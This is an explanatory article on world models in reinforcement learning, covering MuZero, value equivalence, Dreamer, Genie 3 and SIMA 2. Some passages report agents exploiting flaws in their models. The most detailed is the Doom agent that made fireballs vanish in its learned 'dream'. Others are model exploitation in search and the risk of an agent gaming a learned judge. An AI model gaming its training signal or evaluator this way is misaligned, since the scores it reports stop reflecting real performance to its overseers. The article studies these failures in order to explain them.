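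Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, train one model on many simulated humanoid tasks at once. They argue that the tasks may require different actions but share the same physics, so experience from one task improves predictions for the others. Researchers who have an exact simulator can still use it instead of a learned model. For example, *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) runs Gumbel search on an exact simulator of geometry.

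MuZero's first use outside research was video compression. Fortune (2022) reports that DeepMind treated each frame of a video as a step in a game. MuZero chose a setting that determines how many bits a frame gets. According to 9to5Google, this reduced the bitrate by an average of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. According to The Decoder, MuZero is also the basis for ARTUµ, which the US Air Force has used to control sensors and navigation in flight.

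More recently, Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to industrial optimisation in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound*. They work on problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many power stations to switch on. The standard solver repeatedly splits such a problem in two, and its speed depends heavily on which quantity it splits on. Testing a split is slow because the solver has to work through both halves, so they trained a MuZero-style model to predict what a split would lead to without doing the underlying calculations.

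The program can also choose splits straight from its policy, which allows a direct comparison between choosing with and without testing the options internally first. With the policy alone, solving took half as long as with earlier reinforcement-learning methods. On one of the four types of problem, the researchers also let the program search before each choice. The solver then needed up to about 20% fewer subproblems, and up to about 50% fewer on larger problems. But searching takes time, and on the larger problems the program finished fastest with only nine simulations per choice.

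### Does MuZero test its moves?

MuZero clearly meets two of the four requirements for an internal test. Its predictions affect which moves survive, because they determine the values that steer the search. Its choice of move also depends on the search result, because it chooses from the visit counts. In the two-move example, the network would favour A without the search but favours B after 50 simulations.

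MuZero less clearly meets the requirement that the agent form candidates, because it does not try every legal move. After 800 simulations, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 still scores less than 0.04, so the search will not try it if another move has a value of 0.5. MuZero has then rejected the move because of its learned prior, without simulating it. Relying on the prior has an advantage when the model is imperfect, since He and colleagues found that the prior steers the search towards moves whose results the model predicts more accurately.

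MuZero also predicts the outcomes of its candidates, but only as latent states, rewards and values. It resembles the small-maze agent that predicts one step and then looks up a stored score, but it can predict many steps before relying on a learned value. It therefore has a similar weakness. If someone changed a rule of chess after training, MuZero would keep searching under the old rule until it learned from new games. AlphaZero, given the new rule, would immediately simulate the right positions, although its priors and values would still come from the old game.

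## World models that predict only rewards and values

A world model that predicts the next screen image in a racing game has to predict the shapes of the clouds, even though the player doesn't need to know them. The clouds may also fill more of the image than the car in front. DeepMind avoided this problem in MuZero by training it to predict only rewards, values and good moves. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that a model's limited capacity is better used on what the agent will use the model for.

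### Value equivalence

An agent that plans with values uses its model for one calculation over and over again. It starts with a guess at the value of every state. For each state, it then works out the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen, and this becomes the new guess. This step is the Bellman update:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here v is the current guess, A is the action that the policy π picks in state s, r is the reward and S′ is the state that follows. If the agent keeps repeating the update, its guesses approach the true values of following π, whatever it guessed at first.

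The agent's model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. If T̃ is the update under the second model, this means

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π and v in the sets.

Suppose a delivery robot turns left in a corridor. One model predicts that it will reach the kitchen, and another predicts the office. Both predict a reward of 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and both rooms have a value of 10, each model gives turning left a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A planner that uses only these values cannot distinguish the two models, even though they predict different locations.

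The two models are no longer equivalent if we add a second value function, for a policy that also turns left here but later recharges the robot in the kitchen. Under this function, the kitchen is worth 10 and the office is worth 4. The first model still gives 10, but the second gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

Adding policies and functions rules out more models, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly this happens when the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, none of them a combination of the others, at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) numbers in the model remain free. A model with 10 states and 4 actions starts with 360 free numbers. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200, and four policies and ten functions leave none.

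They also tested the idea on a maze with four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They restricted the size of the models and trained some to match the Bellman updates and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Planning with the models trained to match Bellman updates generally gave better policies, and in the maze and the catching game the advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted.

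### Wrong models that still plan perfectly

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the definition of value equivalence. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy's value, the total reward from following it, is the same in the model as in the real environment. The model does not have to give correct updates for arbitrary functions.

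A wrong model can meet this condition even if the set contains every possible policy. The paper proves that the best policy in any of these models is also the best policy in the real environment. If part of the state never affects value, as with the clouds, the model can predict anything about it.

In a grid version of the four-room maze, one such model included many diagonal moves, which the real maze does not allow. These errors balanced out, so the model still gave every policy the right value.

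The proof requires the model to be right about every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always picks the same action in the same state. If the model is wrong about only the best policy, a planner could still miss it.

### MuZero's three losses

To train MuZero, DeepMind takes a stretch of a past game, encodes the first position as a latent state and runs the model forward through the next five actions that MuZero took in that game. Training then tries to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's three predictions at each step are from their targets.

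| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward MuZero received at that step |
| Value | In board games, the final result; in Atari, the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows |
| Policy prior | The share of visits that the search gave to each move |

The total loss adds up the errors over the starting position and the five predicted steps:

L = Σ (reward loss + value loss + policy loss)

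The formula also includes a small penalty for large network weights. No term compares a predicted latent state with the real next position. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that MuZero can therefore learn its own internal rules for the game, as long as they help it plan accurately.

Grimm and colleagues (2021) connect this loss to the theory. They prove that, for a simplified version of the loss and assuming that errors in the values are fairly smooth, reducing the reward and value losses lowers an upper limit on how far the model is from proper value equivalence. However, the result covers only MuZero's current policy, while the guarantee of perfect planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. They tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies and training the model on the values of those policies too, which gave a small improvement across 57 Atari games.

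When outcomes are random, the loss can also favor a wrong model over a correct one. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model that samples from these two outcomes is exactly right, but its sample often differs from what happened in the recorded game. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has a lower loss, even though such a state may not exist.

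Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that the extra loss equals the variance of the values the model predicts, which is 25 in this example. Training with this loss can therefore favour models whose predictions vary too little, even when their average is wrong. Their correction estimates the variance from several samples and subtracts it. This improved results on simulated humanoid control tasks but made less difference on simulated dog tasks. They also prove that a model without randomness can correctly predict the average value one step ahead, which supports MuZero's original design. However, an agent with such a model could not distinguish a guaranteed value of 5 from an equal chance of 0 or 10.

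### How accurate is MuZero's model?

He and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They compared the total reward that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the real game would give.

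The first test used the agent's usual policy, which should be the easiest case because it had produced the training data. The model's predictions were almost exactly right over very short horizons, but the error grew with each step. The longest horizon tested was the same as in training, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

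The researchers also checked every eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every four-action sequence in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a serious weakness for planning, because a search is most useful when it finds better actions than the agent would usually take.

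To see how much this matters, they had the agents search without the policy prior, so the search initially favored no action. They also replaced the learned values at the end of each simulation with random rollouts in the model, so that good values could not hide a bad model. In Cart Pole, the search worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

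With the prior restored, searching beat simply following the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The gains in the first two were small compared with those possible with the true rules. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the prior helps so much partly because it keeps the search on action sequences for which the model's predictions are more accurate. Without the prior, a search can more easily settle on actions that score well only because the model is wrong, a problem known as model exploitation.

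Despite these results, MuZero in its normal form, with learned values, did much better with search than without it in all three games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's search kept up with one using the true rules even when both had 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. MuZero also learned efficiently. A version that searched old games again to get better training targets reached a median Atari score of 731% of the human level from 200 million frames per game, while the best model-free program in the comparison reached 431%.

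A flawed model can work so well partly because a search averages many predictions. In Go on a small board, Guei and colleagues found that the average of several predicted values was more accurate than a single one, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Longer searches kept improving MuZero's play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and *Ms. Pacman*, where the model was less accurate, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

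### Consequences missing from the model

A Popperian creature can reject an action internally only for consequences that its model represents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase in its path.

A value-equivalent model does not have to predict what happens to the vase. If a broken vase has never changed the robot's reward, the values will be the same whether the model predicts that the vase will break, predicts that it will stay upright, or predicts nothing about it. The robot may test the route past the vase in hundreds of rollouts and find nothing wrong. This test meets the four requirements for an internal test, but it covers only reward.

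A robot that accurately predicts the whole room would also knock over the vase if it had the same reward. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that an agent may see a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that scratches are undesirable. But the robot that predicts the whole room is easier to correct. If someone adds a penalty for broken vases, it can use its existing predictions to choose another route straight away, as the model-based agent did when someone emptied the cheese box. The robot with the value-equivalent model may first have to learn which actions break vases. A person who inspected its rollouts might also find no warning of the damage.

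Latent learning shows the same difference. Before Blodgett's rats found any food, the reward everywhere in the maze was zero, unless curiosity counts as a reward, so every model of the maze was value equivalent, even one with all the turns in the wrong places. The rats that quickly ran the right way after finding food had learned more than value equivalence required.

Gaps in a model can make an agent careless or too cautious. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its model does not treat driving fast through puddles as a problem. They also describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars' software did not account for the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving, so the developers later added this information.

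A value-equivalent model can leave out the vase but does not have to. A neural network may encode information it does not need, and the model would have to represent the vase if the broken pieces blocked the robot's way and reduced its reward. The risk of leaving something out is greatest for side effects that did not affect reward during training but matter to people.

One response is to make more things count towards reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a reward for keeping the agent able to do other tasks later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that an agent avoided many side effects when it had to preserve its ability to earn just one additional, randomly generated reward. Under value equivalence, each additional reward adds value functions that the model has to get right, but the model still doesn't need to track the vase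 unless one of those rewards depends on it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the environment fully, and it doesn't establish this for an agent trained for a single goal, such as MuZero.

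### Training the model to predict more

Another response is to keep MuZero's losses and add one that makes the model predict more than reward. A reconstruction loss trains the network to turn its latent states back into observations, such as screen images. A consistency loss compares the latent state that the model predicts with the one that the network computes from the real next observation. In the notation for MuZero, with g giving only the next latent state, it is

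‖g(h(oₜ), aₜ) − h(oₜ₊₁)‖²

where oₜ is the observation and aₜ the action at time t.

The reconstruction loss pushes the network to record anything visible, including the vase. The consistency loss only requires the model to predict whatever h already records, so if h leaves out the vase, the predicted and real latent states can still match perfectly.

Consistency losses still often improve performance. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) added one to MuZero and found that scores were much worse without it. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) tested a different world model on five Atari games and found that removing the consistency loss significantly reduced performance in most of them. Voelcker and colleagues needed a loss of this kind to make any progress on the humanoid tasks. But *LightZero* (2023) reports that a consistency loss slowed early learning in tic-tac-toe, where each position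 differs from the next by one mark.

Guei and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero and found that it had little overall effect on play. The average score rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in *Ms. Pacman* but fell from 383 to 359 in *Breakout*. The reconstructed *Breakout* images often lacked the ball, which the agent needs to track to play well. The latent state may still have contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder did not recover, so the flawed images do not prove that the model lacked this information.

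The main objection to reconstruction is that it often wastes capacity on backgrounds and other irrelevant details (*R2-Dreamer*, 2026). Several groups have therefore modified Dreamer, an agent that normally learns by reconstructing its observations, to predict its own internal representations instead. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched Dreamer's performance on the survival game Crafter this way. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports better results on memory and navigation tasks, and results similar to those of strong existing agents on control tasks.

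Higher scores do not show that a model has become more accurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured accuracy separately in three simple control tasks. They ran each model forward through a recorded sequence of actions and compared its predicted latent states with those it computed from the real observations. A perfect model would reach 100% on this measure.

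One of the agents was TD-MPC2, which trains with a consistency loss as well as reward and value losses. In Cart Pole, its model scored 97% after 10 steps when given the exact positions and speeds, but only 30% when learning from images. The agent still solved the task from images. When it had to plan with the model alone, without the parts that predict rewards, values and actions, its performance fell sharply in the image versions of Cart Pole and a pendulum task, so those parts had been compensating for a poor model.

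LeWM, which trains without any reward, had the opposite problem. Its predictions from images scored 97% after 10 steps in Cart Pole, but an agent planning with it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when LeWM learned from exact positions and speeds. LeWM could not predict accurately enough for as long as it takes to swing the pole upright, and it had no learned values to estimate later rewards.

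## How Dreamer learns from imagined experience

MuZero runs its model while choosing a move. The cheese-maze agent that corrected its scores overnight instead ran its model between decisions, then acted from the updated scores. Richard Sutton built agents that work this way around 1990 and called the design Dyna. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which applies the same idea with neural networks and learns from images.

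### Dyna

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes an agent that repeats a short loop. The agent starts from a place in a maze, chooses an action, and finds out where the action leads and what reward it brings. It then adjusts its estimate of the starting place's value and its tendency to choose that action there. After a real step, it also updates its world model. In an imagined step, the world model supplies the next place and the reward, and the agent learns from them in the same way as from a real step.

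Sutton tested this on a 6-by-9 grid where the only reward was at the goal. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned the right move for just one more square on each trip, working back from the goal. With 100, the agent knew good moves for squares almost all the way back to the start by the end of its second trip, and it usually took the best route by its fourth.

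Each hypothetical step in Dyna covers only one action, not a whole route. But once the square next to the goal has a high value, a hypothetical step onto it raises the value of the square before it, and in this way higher values spread backwards from the goal. With enough steps, this gives the same result as a deep search.

Sutton also changed the maze after the agents had learned it, blocking the short route and opening a longer one. Two versions of Dyna that store a score for each action found the new route after about 800 steps. The version described above, which keeps a separate policy, earned almost no reward in the next 2,000 steps. It still took ten hypothetical steps for every real one, but these did not change its policy in time.

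In another experiment, he opened a shortcut and left the old route in place. The only version that found it gave itself a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time. The others did not explore that spot, so their models still had a wall there, and imagined trips through those models could not reveal the gap.

### Dreamer's training cycle

Dreamer has three parts: a world model, a critic that estimates values, and an actor, which is the policy. It acts in the real environment, stores what happens, trains the world model on the stored experience, and then trains the critic and actor on rollouts from the model. It then repeats the cycle with the improved actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the deep-learning form of Dyna's planning loop.

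*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Its world model is a recurrent network, which carries a memory, h, from one step to the next. At each step, an encoder combines h with the current image to produce a code, z. Together, h and z form the latent state. Another part of the network learns to predict z from h alone. Once it does this well, Dreamer can continue without images by feeding in an action, updating h, predicting the next z and repeating.

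The network also has to reconstruct the image from the latent state, and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Reconstruction prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code, which would be easy to predict but would contain no information.

To train the critic and actor, Dreamer takes latent states from its stored experience and starts a rollout from each one, with the actor choosing the actions. DreamerV3's rollouts have a horizon of 16 steps. The rollouts take little compute because they contain no images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues ran 2,500 at once on a single graphics processor (GPU) with DreamerV2 in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Starting from real states and stopping early also gives the model's errors less time to build up. Another method, MBPO, uses short rollouts for the same reason, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

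### Scoring a rollout

A reward may come long after a 16-step rollout has ended, so Dreamer needs the critic to estimate what follows. But the critic is still learning and may be wrong. Dreamer therefore combines the critic's estimates with the predicted rewards in a λ-return (lambda-return), which it calculates backwards from the end of the rollout:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, v(sₜ₊₁) is the critic's value for the next state, and Rₜ₊₁ is the λ-return from the next step. At the last step there is no Rₜ₊₁, so the critic's value replaces everything in the square brackets. If λ is 0, the calculation uses one predicted reward and then the critic's value. If λ is 1, it uses all the predicted rewards and adds the critic's value only at the end. DreamerV2 sets λ to 0.95.

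The table works through a three-step rollout with γ at 0.9.

| Step | Predicted reward | Critic's value for the next state | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 10) = 8.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 8.73) ≈ 7.55 |

With λ at 0, the return for step 1 would be only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the critic's estimate does not yet reflect later rewards. With λ at 1, it would be 8.1.

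Suppose the critic had given the starting state a value of 3. Training moves this estimate towards 7.55. The first action turned out 4.55 better than expected, so training also makes the actor more likely to choose it in that state.

In another rollout from the same state, the actor might try an action that takes the agent over a cliff. If the world model predicts no reward and the end of the episode, the return is 0, which is 3 less than expected. The actor then becomes less likely to choose that action, without the agent having to try it in the real environment. However, the model can predict the fall only if it has learned from similar experience, so an agent that collects its own experience will probably really fall a few times first.

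The first Dreamer calculated how a small change to each action would change the return, and adjusted its actor accordingly. It could do this because every part of the agent was a neural network. DreamerV3 instead uses the simpler method in the example for all its tasks. It also gives the actor a small reward for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring.

### DreamerV3's results

Researchers usually have to retune a reinforcement-learning program for each new kind of task. Hafner and colleagues instead ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and *Minecraft*. It matched or beat specialised programs almost everywhere, and it outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computing power. The main exception was a test that allows only two hours of play per Atari game, where EfficientZero, a version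 of MuZero that searches before each move, still scored highest. EfficientZero also reset levels early, though, which makes the two hard to compare.

In *Minecraft*, getting a diamond requires first collecting or making a series of other items, from logs to an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items, including the diamond, and learned without human examples. All ten of the agents the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other programs they tested did. Each agent trained on one GPU for nine days. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which first learned from recordings of human play, used 720 GPUs for nine days.

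*TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond at some point in training, but not in every episode.

The researchers also made the game easier by letting blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent that picks at random from 25 actions has about one chance in 10⁵⁶⁰ of holding it for 400 steps in a row. Imagined experience would be unlikely to help, because a model trained without examples of blocks breaking has no basis for predicting what happens next.

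The researchers switched off different training signals on 14 tasks to find out which ones DreamerV3's world model learns from. Performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations and much less on predicting rewards and values. MuZero, by contrast, gained little from reconstruction. Dreamer may not need to reconstruct images, since Dreamer-CDP did as well without it, but it seems to need a richer training signal than reward.

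### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

Earlier Dreamers trained their actors entirely inside the model, but they kept returning to the real environment for new data. On the podcast TalkRL, Hafner explains that this data corrected flaws in the model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed this step, partly because a half-trained robot can be dangerous to run. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI recorded from paid players, and it does not play the game itself until its training is over.

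Training has three phases. First, the world model learns to predict the recorded video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent then learns to copy the players (behaviour cloning) and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. In the last phase, the agent runs rollouts from recorded moments and uses them to improve its policy, with a penalty for moving too far from the copied behaviour.

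Two precautions make overly optimistic predictions less likely. The world model receives the agent's actions but not its task. Otherwise it might learn that players who try to get iron usually succeed, and predict iron whatever the agent does. In the later phases, the researchers also trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than on stretches they had selected because the player succeeded.

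The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of up to an hour, each in a new world. Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of subtasks, so it did not have to work out the order in which to obtain the items. The table shows how often the agents obtained three of the items.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained on recordings only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
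| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Behaviour cloning, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4 before training on rollouts | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows show the effect of the rollouts, because both agents have the same world model and learned from the same recordings. The rollouts made little difference to how often the agent got the stone pickaxe, which it could already get by copying. But they raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get it from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The diamond result is less certain, since 0.7% is only seven episodes. It also isn't comparable with DreamerV3's result, because DreamerV3 could practise in the game and had simpler controls for crafting.

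The world model is still far from a copy of the game. It can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. But it needs few recordings that include the players' actions. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's accuracy improved by at least 85% as much as it did with actions for all of them.

Later projects apply this kind of training to robots. *Dream to Remember* (2026) adjusts an existing robot policy inside a world model. A small classifier predicts whether each imagined state completes the task, and the policy receives a reward when the prediction is positive. The rollout ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 90%, so the policy can't collect extra reward by staying in the finished state. The researchers did not train a reward classifier for a second world model, A2World, because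 A2World was not accurate enough to train a policy in.

A changed policy can also reach situations missing from the world model's training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which addresses this by feeding the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model. This restores some of the correction that was lost in Dreamer 4.

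### Is Dreamer a Popperian creature?

Dreamer rejects bad actions in imagination while it trains. When it acts in the real environment, it takes each action straight from the actor, "without lookahead" in Hafner and colleagues' words. Sutton (1991) likewise writes in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* that in Dyna "no planning intervenes between perception and action". A finished DreamerV3 would choose exactly the same actions without its critic, its reward predictor or the part that predicts the next z. It would still need the encoder and the memory, which supply the actor's information about the current situation.

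Dreamer can still reasonably be called Popperian, because during training it meets all four requirements for an internal test. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, the predicted returns determine which actions become more likely, and the agent later behaves accordingly. Dennett's flight simulator works like this too, since pilots who have practised in one may react to a real emergency without first imagining the alternatives. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of agent as doing the computation for planning during training, so that its policy "implicitly encodes the outcome of many imagined trajectories".

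The actor's response is arguably a reflex, because none of those tests was about the agent's current situation. The actor network responds to a new situation according to how it resembles those it trained on. If the situations differ in a way that matters, for example because a bridge that always held has now collapsed, nothing in the agent's design checks for the difference before the agent steps forward. Training also makes the actor's successful actions more likely, as reward does for a Skinnerian creature, and in that sense the actor is a Skinnerian creature that learns in a simulator. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not include background planning in its definition of planning, which covers only what an agent does when it chooses an action.

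The two descriptions fit different stages of the same agent. Dreamer tests actions internally while it trains, and a robot that keeps training as it works can continue doing so between actions. *Physical AI* gives the example of DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer that updates its world model and policy while it controls a physical robot. Once training stops, the policy is a learned reflex, acquired partly from imagined mistakes. It could still be testing actions only if the actor network had learned to look ahead internally, which its design does not require.

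In the small maze where X and Y swap destinations, a trained Dreamer agent would keep going left, even with a corrected world model, until it trained on new rollouts. An agent that runs rollouts when it chooses would turn right immediately. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this fast adaptation as a key advantage of decision-time planning, provided that the model is accurate.

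It is less clear which approach performs better overall. The first Dreamer used the same kind of world model as PlaNet, an earlier agent that planned afresh at every decision. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points and PlaNet 332. But PlaNet counted only the rewards within its rollouts, while Dreamer also had a critic to estimate later ones, so the timing of planning does not fully explain the gap. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two approaches for tasks that require fast responses. Background planning, which Dreamer uses, did better in the classic versions of the methods. In modern versions, decision-time planning, which PlaNet uses, did as well or better, including when agents had to transfer what they had learned to a new task.

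An agent can also use its model both to plan and to train its policy. MuZero searches before each move and trains its policy on the results, and *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses the same type of model to plan in the game *Flappy Bird* and to train a policy for Atari *Boxing*. If the model is wrong, an agent that plans before acting may make a bad decision, but it stops doing so once the model is corrected. An agent like Dreamer can keep the error in its policy after the correction, until further training removes it.

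## Training and testing agents in generated environments

Dreamer's world model is built into the agent, but some companies now build world models separately, for any agent or person to use. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates a landscape or a street from a written description. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that a prototype based on Genie 3 was open to paying subscribers in the US. An agent in one of these worlds sends the model an action and gets back the next picture, as it would from a video game.

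In a generated world, a separate model, rather than the agent, predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. The agent learns from those consequences as a Skinnerian creature does, except that its mistakes are harmless.

When developers run a robot's policy in a generated kitchen and discard it because it drops the plates, the developers, rather than the robot, are testing a hypothesis offline. The designers of the *Queen Mary* did the same with a model ship in a tank. Such a trial is internal to the agent only if we count the developers and their simulator as part of the agent.

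An agent that trains in a world model may learn the model's mistakes, whether the model is part of the agent or separate from it. The clearest example comes from an agent that had its own model.

### The Doom agent that cheated in its dream

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside its own learned version of a video game. Their paper, *World Models*, has the same title as the 2026 survey quoted earlier. They used a level of *Doom* in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs at the agent. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). It solves the level if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

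Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. The first compressed each picture into 64 numbers. The second, a recurrent network, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then used the second network in place of the game and called this substitute a dream. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chose the agent's actions. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many versions of the controller in the dream and built on the ones that survived longest.

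In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Both are examples of model exploitation, since neither works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the cheat was possible. The dream only approximated the game. It did not even keep the number of monsters right, and it was least reliable in situations unlike those in the recordings. The controller also received the predicting network's memory as an input. In the dream, this was like seeing the game engine's internal state, which made it easier to find ways to manipulate the engine.

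To fix this, they made the dream more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next moments, and a temperature setting, τ, changes these probabilities before the network picks one. It works like the temperature in MuZero's choice of moves, but with probabilities in place of visit counts. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing, a τ of 0.5 lowers the chance to about 1.2%, and a τ of 0.1 lowers it to about one in 3.5 billion. A τ of 1.3 raises it to about 16%. A high temperature also makes the fireballs' paths less predictable, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason.

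Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The controller trained at a temperature of 0.1 had the best score in the generated environment but the worst in the actual game, where it did slightly worse than random play. At that temperature, the generated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it could score well without finding a flaw in the model or learning to dodge. The controller trained at 1.15 survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the actual game, although its results varied widely from game to game. The best earlier score on the public leaderboard was 820.

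The researchers needed trials in the real game to find the best temperature, because the dream scores fell every time the temperature rose, while the scores in the game rose and then fell.

### Worlds made from a text prompt

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a far more general simulator. It generates 720p video at 24 frames per second from a text prompt and the user's subsequent movements. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather. The worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model can draw on frames from up to about a minute earlier. It generates each frame from the previous ones, so errors tend to build up.

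Google DeepMind has trained an agent in these worlds. The agent, SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), is a version of the company's Gemini model that plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. It receives the images on the screen but not the kind of hidden information about the world's state that helped the *Doom* agent cheat.

The researchers gave SIMA 2 navigation tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Another Gemini model watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. SIMA 2 had not trained in natural landscapes, but its scores also rose on most tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

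However, those landscapes also came from Genie 3, so the result shows only that skills carried over from one kind of generated world to another. The researchers did not test whether the skills carry over to a physical robot. An agent may also learn to exploit flaws in the judge, just as it may exploit flaws in the simulator.

An experiment in *ASKA*, an ordinary video game about Viking villagers, gives some evidence against this second worry. SIMA 2 had never trained on the game and at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed Gemini's threshold for success on all of them. In a separate run, Gemini both chose and scored the tasks. The researchers then gave the resulting agent instructions by hand, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. *ASKA*'s own rules determine whether a player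 can build a shelter, so this evidence of progress does not depend on Gemini's scores.

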